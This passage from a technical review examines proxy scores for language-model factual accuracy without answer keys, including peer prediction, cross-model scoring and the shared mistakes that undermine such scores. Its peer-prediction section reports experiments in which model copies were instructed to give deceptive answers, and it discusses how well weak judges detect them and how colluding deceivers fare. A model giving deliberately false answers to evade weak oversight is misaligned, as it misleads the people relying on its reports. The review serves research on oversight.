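When models answered TriviaQA from memory, the target's own entropy beat both cross-model scores. The worst cross-model result came from the version with a source text, where Qwen-7B's perplexity on Mistral-7B's answers had an AUROC of 0.42, while Mistral's own entropy reached 0.85. An AUROC below 0.5 means that right answers tended to have higher perplexity than wrong ones. Gorbett and Jana attribute this result to the two models' nearly equal accuracy, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the same verifier reached only 0.47 on OLMo-7B, which was 13 points less accurate. Both targets' perplexity on their own answers also had an AUROC below 0.5, so the wording of the answers may have skewed the scores. For example, a verifier that assigns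 a high probability to "Nothing happens" can assign a low one to "The seeds pass through you", although both are true.

A verifier of the same size from another family was often enough on MMLU, while more accurate verifiers did better on TriviaQA. Gorbett and Jana didn't test verifiers weaker than the target, which are all an evaluator has when the target is the best available model.

### Surprisingly likely answers

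Some answers have a high probability whatever the question. Asked which Dutch city is the seat of government, a model may favour Amsterdam over The Hague partly because Amsterdam comes up so much more often. Goel (2023), in *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*, corrects for this with a ratio:

score = P(answer | question) / P(answer | "?")

The score is the answer's probability after the question divided by its probability after a bare question mark. Suppose Amsterdam has a probability of 0.4 after the question and 0.004 after the bare question mark, while The Hague has 0.3 and 0.001. Amsterdam is the more likely answer to the question, but it scores 100 and The Hague scores 300.

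The idea comes from research on paying people for answers that nobody can check. Under the Bayesian Truth Serum, a payment rule from 2004, people give their own answer and forecast everyone else's, and they are rewarded for answers that are more common than forecast. Surprisingly Popular, a voting rule for crowds, uses the same principle.

Goel had older base models, which had not been tuned on human feedback, choose among the listed answers in TruthfulQA. The table shows the share of questions on which each rule chose a true answer.

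| Model | Highest probability | Highest probability, adjusted for length | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 36% | 36% | 52% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 34% | 54% | 58% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 43% | 55% | 59% |

LLaMA-2 7B gained 24 points, but adjusting for length alone accounted for 20 of them. The ratio also matched or beat plain probability in nearly all tests on two other benchmarks, so it does more than reverse the choices on a set of trick questions.

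The ratio does badly when the true answer is generic. In the "Misinformation" category, where the right reply is often "I have no comment", LLaMA-2 7B's score fell from 75% to 8%. On questions about logical falsehoods, it fell from 86% to 29%. The ratio also can't remove a misconception tied to one question. For example, "An apple" is much more likely after a question about the forbidden fruit in Eden than after a bare question mark, although the Bible doesn't name the fruit.

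Goel took both probabilities in the ratio from the model that chose the answer. Taking them from a reference model instead would make the ratio a cross-model score, with less reward for answers that are common everywhere.

### Peer prediction

*Peer prediction* scores an answer by how much it helps to predict someone else's. Economists developed it in 2005 to reward honest reports, such as reviews, when nobody can verify them. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) explains that the original version assumes everyone starts with the same beliefs and then observes one noisy signal of what they are reporting on. Honest reports are correlated because the signals have a common cause.

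Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply the method to language models with three roles:

- The *source* is the model whose answer receives the score.
- The *target* is another model whose answer has to be predicted. In peer prediction, the word does not mean the model under evaluation.
- The *expert* is a model, possibly a very small one, that assigns a probability to the target's answer before and after reading the source's.

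The source's score is

log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

Suppose we ask when *Pride and Prejudice* came out, and the target answers 1813. Before reading the source's answer, the expert gives "1813" a probability of 0.10. This probability and the ones below are invented.

| Source's answer | Expert's probability for "1813" | Source's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1813 | 0.60 | 1.79 |
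| In the nineteenth century | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| It is a famous novel | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1815 | 0.05 | −0.69 |

The vague answer is true but scores low because it rules out few possible targets. "It is a famous novel" scores zero because the expert could predict the target equally well without it. Subtracting the earlier log-probability thus serves the same purpose as FEWL's penalty. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024) gives a similar example from peer review, where a careless review mentions features common to most machine-learning papers but misses the elegant proof in the paper under review.

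If the target had answered 1815, the false answer would have helped instead. Every participant serves in turn as source and as target, while the experts are a separate group of models. A participant's final score is the sum of its results as source against the others, so a mistake scores higher when more participants share it.

### Why the scores are relative

If the expert's probabilities are correct, the average score over many questions equals the mutual information between two models' answers. Mutual information measures how much knowing one answer reduces uncertainty about the other. The next table gives the mutual information for questions split evenly between yes and no, with targets that err equally often in both directions.

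| Source | Target's accuracy | Agreement | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 90% | 90% | 0.37 |
| Always right | 80% | 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% accurate, independent errors | 80% | 74% | 0.12 |
| Always wrong | 80% | 20% | 0.19 |
| Copies the target | 80% | 100% | 0.69 |

A perfect model scores 0.37 or 0.19 depending on which model it helps to predict, so neither number can be an error rate. Qiu and colleagues therefore use the scores to compare models on the same questions, with the same participants and experts. They suggest combining many comparisons into ratings like those used for chess players. Such ratings would rank models but still not give the share of their answers that are false.

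The always-wrong source gets the same score as the perfect one because a good expert would learn to reverse its answers. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) proves that a large class of payment rules has the same weakness when answers are relabelled. FEWL's fixed similarity function avoids this weakness.

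Mutual information is also symmetric. With only two participants and a perfect expert, each model would help to predict the other equally well, and their scores would tie. Any difference would come from flaws in the expert's probabilities. With three participants, one model can outscore another by predicting the third better. (The algorithm as printed also pairs each model with itself, which would favour long or unusual answers. The proofs leave these pairs out.)

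Because the score is logarithmic, a single answer can greatly change a source's total. If the expert's probability fell from 0.10 to 0.000001, the source would lose 11.5 points, more than it would earn from six correct answers at 1.79 points each. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) therefore favours total variation, the bounded measure behind FEWL, and estimates it by asking a model whether two texts come from the same source. The method detected manipulation in ten domains, but the paper recommends using it alongside the judgement of experts in the field rather than as a ranking by itself. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (2026) treats the logarithmic and total-variation scores as two settings of one framework. The framework's guarantee against manipulation is looser when the estimates of mutual information are less accurate.

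Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025) avoid token probabilities in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, which they consider brittle for comparing very different web pages. They break the text into claims and have a model decide whether each page supports or contradicts each claim. A page's score is how often it agrees with other pages on the same claim, minus how often its position on one claim matches their positions on a different claim. Two sources with 90% and 80% accuracy would get 0.24 on balanced claims, the same as the chance-corrected agreement in the earlier examples. The claims used to score a page come from the other pages, so its writer can't choose them.

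### What the theorems guarantee

Qiu and colleagues first extend a known result about three people to any number of participants. The result assumes a shared prior, meaning that all participants and experts assign the same probabilities to every combination of honest answers. Under that assumption, it is an equilibrium for everyone to answer honestly, so no participant can expect a higher score by changing its own answers if the others are honest. No other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score.

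The reason is the data-processing inequality again, since a dishonest answer is an altered version of the honest one.

"Honest" here means that a model reports its own answer. A model that reports a misconception it holds is honest in this sense, so under the theorem it is rewarded for doing so. The guarantee covers what a participant gains by changing its own answers, not whether the most accurate participant gets the highest score.

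Language models trained on different data won't share a prior, so a second theorem allows their priors to differ. It assumes that participants' and experts' priors are independent draws from one population and vary only within limits. If everyone else is honest, a participant can then expect to gain at most a small amount ε by changing its own answers. This holds with probability 1 − δ if the number of participants and the number of experts are both at least

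(16(I₀ + L₀)/ε) × log((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ)

I₀ limits how much one answer can reveal about another, L₀ limits how far two priors can disagree, and |A| is the number of possible answers. For four-option questions with I₀ = L₀ = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires 1,474 participants and as many experts. For free-form answers of up to about 1,000 characters, it requires more than a million of each. The main experiments used a handful of participants and often a single expert, so the theorem does not support their results.

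### How the scores relate to accuracy

Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions in 85 domains, from mathematics to law, and removed the answer options so that models had to write full answers. They used the answer key only to check the results. In one experiment, Llama-3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters were the participants, and Mistral-7B was the expert. The larger models tended to score higher.

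Across domains, the correlation between peer prediction score and accuracy was 0.50, but it varied greatly by subject:

| Subject | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Biology | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 |
| Physics | 0.75 |
| All science, technology, engineering and mathematics | 0.66 |
| All other subjects | 0.33 |
| Humanities | 0.02 |
| General knowledge | −0.56 |

The method's failure in the last row matters most for measuring factual errors, though that result may rest on few data points. Each point is one model in one domain, so a positive correlation can arise because all three models do well in easy subjects, even if the score doesn't separate the models within a subject. A separate comparison found a positive relationship between score gaps and accuracy gaps for every pair of models, which is better evidence that the score can rank models.

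For single answers, the results depended heavily on the expert. Four models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters answered the questions. The next table shows how strongly each score correlated with whether an answer was correct. The model judge graded each answer from 1 to 10.

| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
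| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

These correlations are weak, even allowing for Qiu and colleagues' point that correlations with a right-or-wrong label tend to look low. If right and wrong answers are equally common and the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a correlation of 0.19 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.61, and 0.24 to about 0.64. With the largest expert, peer prediction would have an AUROC of about 0.41, which is worse than chance. An evaluator can't tell from the scores alone that an expert is producing worse-than-chance results. Qiu and colleagues suggest trying several experts on a small set of questions with known answers, but the method would then need a small answer key.

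The stronger results come from tests of deliberate deception, in which the participants were copies of one model and some were told to give false but convincing answers. When the participants were 5 to 20 times the size of a model judge, the judge did worse than guessing at telling the honest copies from the deceptive ones. Peer prediction improved as the size gap grew and worked with participants more than 100 times the expert's size. Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A weak juror relies more on an informant's testimony than a juror who can work out the answer alone, so a lie does more damage to the weak juror's predictions. The pattern isn't uniform, though. A Qwen expert with 7 billion parameters favoured the honest copy on 81% of questions even though the participants, also Qwen models, had only 1.5 billion.

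The scores also worked as a training signal. Qiu and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones, using 120,000 pairs and a 135-million-parameter expert. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and did better than training on a 7-billion-parameter judge's grades. The result is good evidence that the scores can separate intentional falsehoods from a model's usual answers. Ordinary factual errors are harder to detect because they are unintentional and other models may make them too.

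### Agreeing on something other than the truth

Participants may be able to predict each other better from a signal that is easy to observe than by looking for the truth. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, give the example of students grading each other's essays. Judging the argument takes effort, and careful graders still disagree, but anyone can see an essay's length at a glance.

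If careful graders decide pass or fail correctly 80% of the time and err independently, two of them agree on 68% of essays and earn an average peer prediction score of 0.07. If both instead pass every essay of above-average length, they always agree. When half the essays are longer than average, they score 0.69, about ten times as much for less work. Correcting for chance agreement doesn't help, because length varies from essay to essay just as quality does.

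Gao and colleagues prove that this problem affects every payment rule that relies only on the participants' reports and works without knowledge of how their signals are distributed. For any such rule, there are situations in which honest reporting isn't the best outcome for everyone. If finding the truth takes effort and observing another signal takes none, there are situations in which everyone does better by ignoring the truth. The proof relies on payments depending only on the pattern of reports. If the effortless signal happens to produce the better-paid pattern, participants receive the higher payment even though they reported the wrong signal.

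This doesn't contradict the shared-prior theorem, which assumes that each participant has a single private answer and can only report or distort it. Essay length is a second piece of information that the theorem leaves out. Language models have many such cues, including the phrasing of a question and the misconceptions in their common training text. A model trained on peer prediction scores could drift towards a shared cue without any explicit coordination, because using the cue raises its score. Even when an evaluator only ranks finished models, those that already rely on the same cue score higher for it.

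To remedy this, Gao and colleagues compare some reports with those of a trusted grader, such as a teaching assistant. They prove that, for all the suitable payment rules they knew of, using peer prediction for the unchecked reports never requires fewer checks than paying a constant amount for them. For some of the rules, the proof needs an extra condition on how they score forecasts. With constant pay, the checks only have to make careful work worthwhile for one person. If careful work raises the reward from a check by 0.30 and takes effort worth 0.03, checking 10% of the reports is enough. With peer prediction, the checks also have to outweigh the gain from joining the group that grades by length.

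Qiu and colleagues say that their theorems cover one participant deceiving alone and leave collusion open. They did vary the number of deceptive copies among four Llama-3.1-8B participants:

| Deceptive participants | Expert: Mistral-7B | Expert: SmolLM-360M |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | Honest copies score higher | Honest copies score higher |
| 2 of 4 | Deceptive copies score higher | Honest copies score higher |
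| 3 of 4 | Deceptive copies score higher | Mixed results |

With the small expert, a deceptive participant would also have done better overall by becoming honest while the others stayed as they were. Small experts had the same advantage in another test with three honest and three deceptive models from different families, so the method doesn't only measure closeness to an honest majority. These results are encouraging, but the deceptive models hadn't coordinated their false answers. A group that always gives the *same* false answer would be a harder test, and models that share a misconception behave like such a group.

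### Removing a known shortcut

If an evaluator knows which cheap signal the participants might share, the score can leave it out. Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, do this for reviews of research papers. Their score, GEM, is the same log-probability difference, with another review as the text to predict. GPT-4o first rewrites both reviews in a uniform style so that the similarity of their wording counts for less. A second version, GEM-S, also gives the predicting model the paper's abstract z:

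log P(reference review | candidate review, z) − log P(reference review | z)

A candidate gets no credit for what the abstract already reveals. In the essay example, putting the length in z would reduce the two lazy graders' score from 0.69 to 0, because the expert could predict both grades from the length alone.

Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues compared the scores with an instructor's grades for about 180 student reviews. The rank correlation was 0.30 without rewriting, 0.43 for GEM and 0.48 for GEM-S. A GPT-4o judge did slightly better, at 0.54, but its scores were easier to inflate. Adding the same meaningless sentences to every review raised the judge's scores but not GEM's. When a model invented reviews from the abstract alone, the judge rated them 0.7 standard deviations above real human reviews, while GEM-S rated them 0.6 below.

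In theory, a candidate whose reviews are a noisier version of another's scores no higher than the other, up to the error in the model's probabilities. This assumes that the candidate and the reference are independent given the paper. Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues warn that the references must contain original human information. If GPT-4o wrote all of them, GPT-4o might unfairly receive the highest score. An evaluator who uses only models' answers as references for factual questions faces the same risk, and can't put a shared misconception into z without already knowing that it is false.

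## When models make the same mistakes

Every score described so far can reward a false answer if the reference models give the same false answer. To measure how often models share mistakes, researchers use questions that do have an answer key.

### Measuring shared mistakes

The most direct way to measure how often two models make the same mistakes is to take the questions both got wrong and count how often they gave the same wrong answer. Questions that either model got right don't count, because two accurate models agree most of the time even if their mistakes are unrelated. On a four-option question, two models choosing at random among the three wrong options would match a third of the time.

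Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, calculated this rate for every pair of models on two public leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

Models choosing at random would match less often on Hugging Face than on Helm because most Hugging Face questions have ten options. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm matched more often than random choice would predict.

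In a third test, 20 models rated how well job applicants' CVs fitted job descriptions. For 450 pairs of CV and job description, Kim, Garg and colleagues subtracted a human rating from each model's rating and correlated the differences between models. Two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. This is weaker evidence of shared mistakes, because both differences include the same human rating. If human ratings were as noisy as the models', even models with independent errors would have a correlation of 0.5.

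When one model serves as the answer key for another, the wrong answers they share are counted as correct, which lowers the apparent error rate. The most extreme pair on Helm was Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3. Both were wrong on about 22% of the questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those, although Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models. An evaluator who used one as the key for the other would find an error rate close to zero.

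When two models were both wrong, their answers matched more often if they came from the same developer, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. A shared base architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face, the only leaderboard that lists architectures consistently. More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes. If both models were one standard deviation above average in accuracy, their rate of matching when both were wrong was 5 points higher on Hugging Face and 13.5 points higher on Helm.

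Random choice is a weak baseline, because wrong options are rarely equally plausible. Suppose 80% of the models that fail a question choose one wrong option and 10% choose each of the other two. Two unrelated models that both fail the question would then choose the same wrong option 66% of the time, which is more than the Helm average.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, found a similar effect in repeated answers from GPT-4.1. They took cases where the most common answer was wrong and measured how much of the agreement simulated independent votes would reproduce. Votes spread evenly over the wrong options reproduced only 34% to 55% of it. Votes that followed each question's own pattern of popular wrong answers reproduced 81% to 93% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 59% to 78% on AIME, a mathematics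 contest. Different models may likewise share a mistake simply because a question has one tempting wrong answer, though shared training text could make it tempting. In both cases, the evaluator can't see the error.

Some apparent shared mistakes are correct answers that the answer key marks wrong. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) examined 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same option that the key marked wrong. On six of them, the key was wrong or more than one option was right. Mistakes in the key could also explain part of the link between accuracy and shared errors. If the key is wrong on 2% of questions and models answer those questions correctly, those questions make up 5% of the apparent errors of a model that scores 60%, but 40% of those of a model that scores 95%.

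Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use all the questions and correct for accuracy instead. Their measure is called CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. For models with 90% and 80% accuracy on four-option questions, it is 72.7%, as in the earlier example. If the two models actually agree on 80% of the questions, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.727)/(1 − 0.727), or about 0.27. Independent models would score 0, and identical models that are fully confident would score 1. CAPA uses a model's probabilities for each option, when they are available, instead of its single chosen answer. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

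Both measures need an answer key, either to find the questions that both models got wrong or to calculate their accuracies. An evaluator without a key can only measure shared mistakes on other questions that have one, and assume that the new questions are similar.

### When a reference model serves as the key

Kim, Garg and colleagues also used each developer's most accurate model on Helm as a reference and scored the other models against its answers. Models weaker than the reference generally looked more accurate than they were, especially if they came from the same developer. Models stronger than the reference looked less accurate than they were. If errors were independent, every model that beats guessing would have looked less accurate than it was.

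The following example uses invented figures and a reference with 85% accuracy.

| | Weaker target | Stronger target |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 30% | 10% |
| Target right, reference wrong | 3% | 7% |
| Both wrong, same answer | 9% | 6% |
| Both wrong, different answers | 3% | 2% |
| Apparent error rate | 24% | 11% |

With independent errors and four options, the apparent rates would have been 39% and 23%. Correlated errors bring both figures closer to the true rates here, but the evaluator can't know by how much. The two targets stay in the same order, although the apparent gap between them is 13 points rather than the true 20.

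The order can change if one target resembles the evaluating model more than another does. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models without a reference answer. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, and the correlation between marks and similarity was between 0.35 and 0.65 after correcting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was right more often on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Relying on a judge's own knowledge can favour its relatives in much the same way as using its answers as references.

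### More votes, same mistakes

Using more references helps if their mistakes differ. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five open models, from Gemma-3-4B to Qwen3-235B. Each model answered every yes/no question 25 times, giving 125 votes per question. None of the voting rules consistently beat a single answer. The rules included a simple majority, weights based on the models' stated confidence, and Surprisingly Popular, the crowd-voting rule mentioned earlier.

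The table averages the results for the individual models, with each model's 25 answers voting among themselves.

| Question set | Questions | Single answer | Majority | Weighted by confidence | Surprisingly Popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (reading and general knowledge) | 100 | 72.0% | 73.6% | 73.8% | 74.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 35 | 19.7% | 18.9% | 15.6% | 19.3% |
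| Predict-the-Future (forecasts) | 100 | 50.7% | 50.1% | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| Com2Sense (common sense) | 100 | 63.7% | 46.4% | 46.1% | 49.7% |

These sets are too small to rule out modest gains. With 100 questions, each model's voting accuracy is uncertain by about 9 points in either direction, so gains of around one point, which Ai and colleagues found with weighted votes, would be too small to detect.

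The large drop on Com2Sense seems more likely to come from a scoring problem than from a real failure of voting. GPT-OSS-120B was right in 65% of its single answers but in only 41% of its majority votes. Both figures can be correct only if an average of at least 40% of the votes were right on the questions where the majority was wrong. Votes that close should often produce a different winner when repeated, yet the most common answer changed in only 1.5% of Com2Sense cases when the sampling temperature changed.

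On Humanity's Last Exam, the models were right much less than half the time. The exam's makers had tested its questions on leading models and kept ones that those models got wrong, so a majority vote was likely to be wrong too. On a set like this, the three-model formula would give an accuracy of 80% for models whose error rate is about 80%.

#### Why Surprisingly Popular failed

The Surprisingly Popular method picks the answer that gets more votes than the voters predicted, to try to find a minority who know better than the rest.

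Denisov-Blanch and colleagues illustrate the rule with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose 80% of voters wrongly say "yes" and expect 95% of all voters to agree. The other 20% know the capital is Harrisburg but also know the mistake is common, so they expect 80% to say "yes". The average prediction for "yes" is 92%, but only 80% say it. "No" gets 20% of the votes against a predicted 8%, so the rule correctly picks "no".

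This works only if some voters know the answer and know that most others don't. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found no reliable minority of this kind among their models. The models predicted each other's votes well, but their stated confidence was only weakly related to whether they were right. The answer that got more votes than predicted tended to be right on some question sets and wrong on others. An appendix to the paper states that the rule gives large gains on Humanity's Last Exam, but the paper's own results show none on average.

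The rule also can't correct a unanimous mistake. If every model says yes and they predict on average that 95% will, the actual share of 100% exceeds the prediction, so the rule picks yes even if the correct answer is no.

#### Agreement without anything to know

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also gave the models random strings and asked them for random-looking outputs. The outputs were still correlated between models, although the task involved no facts for them to know or get wrong. Bradley found that GPT-4o strongly preferred some of a question's answer options even when it couldn't see the question. Models may therefore sometimes agree on factual questions because they choose in similar ways, but the random-string test can't show how much of their agreement comes from this.

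*Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports the same findings about polling. It is almost certainly the same work under a later title, so it doesn't count as independent confirmation. Its summary matches the earlier paper, and Jessica Chudnovsky, who co-wrote the earlier paper, called it "our" conference paper in a post that the Stanford AI Lab (2026) shared.

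#### Fifteen models on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence from newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Fifteen models answered 305 four-option questions that legal experts had reviewed. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

The 87% probably isn't comparable with the rates for pairs of models on the leaderboards. It seems to be the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option. If only one model fails, that share is 100%, and if two models choose at random among three wrong options, it averages 67%. Some of the hardest questions were also unfair, such as those about a document the models hadn't received.

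A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting doesn't help, but the vote beat 11 of the 15 models, whose average accuracy was 74.6%. An evaluator without an answer key wouldn't know that Gemini was the best, so they would do better using the vote than picking a model at random.

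Donghwan Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, found the same pattern in smaller groups. Kim formed all 4,060 groups of three from 30 models and tested them on 356 MMLU-Pro questions. The majority vote beat the group's best member in only 10% of the groups. When Kim identified the best member on half of the questions and compared it with the majority vote on the other half, the share rose to 19%.

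#### Confident and wrong

Answers can be wrong even when agreement is strong. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested this with data from 53 graduate students, who had models answer each question 50 times. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the results on GPQA Diamond, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini, when told to reason step by step, reached that level of agreement less often, and 28% of its consistent answers were wrong.

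That test measures a model's agreement with itself, but a small follow-up suggests that different companies' models share some of these consistent mistakes. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 of the questions. The expected rate in the table takes into account that a model may favour certain option letters when it is wrong.

| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong option | Expected |
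|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 67% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 71% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 50% | 27% |

The result for Opus could be due to chance. The expected rate doesn't account for questions with one especially tempting wrong option, so the excess may not come from the companies' training methods or data.

### What shared mistakes do to a proxy score

A vote can rank models well even if it gets many questions wrong. If the errors are independent, any reference that is more accurate than random guessing ranks the targets correctly, so the vote's 84.3% accuracy on Colombian law would be enough. Correlated errors can change the ranking, depending on which targets share them.

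Suppose a reference is wrong on 10% of the questions because of a few common misconceptions and right on all the others.

| Target | Errors shared with the reference | Other errors | True error rate | Apparent error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 8% | 8% | 18% |
| B | 10% | 5% | 15% | 5% |
| C | 10% | 12% | 22% | 12% |

B and C are in the right order, but their apparent error rates are both 10 points too low. A is the best model but ranks last, because its answer is counted as an error on every question where it avoids the misconceptions. If A shared them too, its true error rate would be 18% and its apparent rate 8%, and all three models would be ranked correctly. Shared mistakes therefore distort a ranking only when some targets share more of them than others.

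If the target model and all the reference models give the same false answer, no score based only on their answers can reveal the error, whether the score uses expertise weights, peer prediction or a vote. Finding the error requires outside information, such as a document that contains the correct answer or a person who knows it.

The number of errors hidden this completely depends on the panel and the questions. All 37 of Bradley's models were wrong on 160 of about 12,000 questions (1.3%), and all 15 models were wrong on five of the 305 Colombian law questions (1.6%). GPT-4.1 and the three Claude models were all wrong on six of Ding's 46 questions (13%), which came from a much harder test. These shares are upper limits on completely hidden errors, because models that are all wrong don't always give the same answer. In a large panel, at least one model usually gives a different answer from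 the false one, but the evaluator still doesn't know whether that model is right.

Disagreement is more informative than agreement, because it proves that someone is wrong. Donghwan Kim uses an identity that makes this precise:

average error rate of two models = share both get wrong + ½ × share exactly one gets wrong

If two models give different answers to a question that has one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. Their average error rate is therefore at least half their disagreement rate, however correlated their errors are. For example, two models that disagree on 20% of the questions have an average error rate of at least 10%. In a larger panel, at most one group of models that gave the same answer can be right on each question, so the panel's average error rate is at least the share of models outside the largest group, averaged over all questions.

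This floor can be far below the true error rate. It is only 8% for the correlated models that had 20% error but agreed as often as independent models with 8.8% error. The floor also applies to the panel's average, so any one target could have a lower error rate. Agreement alone gives no upper limit, because a panel that agrees on everything could be wrong about everything.

### Does mixing model families help?

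One remedy is to choose reference models from different developers. In CrossCheckGPT's tests, mixing references from two families nearly removed the advantage that each gave to models from its own family. The leaderboard data suggest that this can only partly address shared mistakes in general.

Kim, Garg and colleagues estimate that, in the Hugging Face data, two models of average accuracy with the same developer and architecture give the same wrong answer on about 54% of the questions that both get wrong. For two models that share neither, the figure is about 40%. Random choice would give 12.7%, so using models that differ in both developer and architecture removes about a third of the excess agreement. In the Helm data, using models from different developers removes less than a tenth of the excess.

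Choosing the models that disagree most isn't a good shortcut, because models also disagree when they are bad at the task. One measure of diversity that Donghwan Kim tested is the share of questions on which at least one of two models is wrong. It ranked groups of three models in almost the same order as their average error rate did, with a rank correlation of 0.99, so choosing the most "diverse" group by this measure would mostly mean choosing the weakest models. But among groups of similar accuracy, those whose members failed together less often gained somewhat more from voting.

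Manrique and colleagues grouped their 15 models by how often they chose the same option and found that the groups followed ability more than developer. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. This comparison includes correct answers, which strong models often share, so it doesn't show that Opus shares more mistakes with Gemini than with Sonnet.

More recent models also agree more where there is no right answer. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) had 18 models from 11 companies choose the most important fifth of the sentences in web documents. They compared these choices with passages that ordinary readers had highlighted for their own purposes. They measured agreement as the overlap between two sets of sentences, minus the overlap expected from the sentences' position and length.

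| Pair | Median agreement beyond what position and length predict |
|---|---|
| Two models from 2024 | 0.056 |
| Two models from 2026 | 0.178 |
| Two small models | 0.041 |
| Two models from different companies | 0.089 |
| Two human readers (average) | 0.040 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, from rival companies, scored 0.203. Pairs of models from different countries agreed about as much as pairs from the same country. The newer models in the study tended to be larger, so Nakayashiki and Watanabe can't say whether age or size matters more. Cutting down the models' choices in the same way as the readers' highlights halved the gap between models and readers.

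The study concerns which passages models treat as important, not whether they get facts right, so it can't show that factual mistakes are becoming more alike. It does suggest that models from different companies can have very similar preferences. The small models agreed with each other no more than human readers did, but small models tend to be less accurate on factual questions, which makes them weaker references.

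## How proxy scores compare with human-written answers

Testing a proxy score requires questions that already have an answer key. Wei and colleagues ran such tests for FEWL, their weighted score, with Falcon-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as references. There appears to be no published replication with models from 2025 or 2026, so how much FEWL would add to a current model's answers remains an open question.

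### Choosing between ready-made answers

Most of these tests involve no target model. The dataset supplies a true and a false answer to each question, and FEWL succeeds if it gives the true one a higher score.

The main test used 940 questions from CHALE, a dataset in Wei's code repository. Each question has one answer that is right and informative, one that is wrong and uninformative, and one that is right or informative but not both. The table shows how often the right and informative answer outscored the wrong and uninformative one. Guessing would give 50%.

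| Method | Falcon-7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reference answer | 51.8% | 62.9% | 65.9% |
| One reference answer, with penalty | 52.9% | 66.6% | 69.0% |
| Five reference answers, equal weights, no penalty | 52.2% | 65.5% | 67.9% |
| FEWL | 58.7% | 70.4% | 73.2% |

FEWL did better than the simpler methods with every reference model, and FEWL with GPT-3.5 did better than scoring against a single plain answer from GPT-4. Even so, the best version put more than a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order.

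FEWL also ranked the right answer above the in-between one 72.7% of the time with GPT-4, almost the same rate as for the fully wrong answer. With a single reference answer and no penalty, the fully wrong answer was slightly harder to reject than the in-between one for all three reference models, though one would expect it to be easier. The score therefore doesn't seem to closely track how false an answer is. Because some of the in-between answers are true but vague, ranking them lower partly rewards detail.

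To save time, Wei and colleagues took all five reference answers from one model. The weights in this test therefore compare several answers from the same model, such as GPT-4, rather than answers from different models. The test shows a benefit from sampling one reference model several times, but it leaves largely untested FEWL's central idea of giving more weight to models with more knowledge of the subject.

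### What the weights contributed

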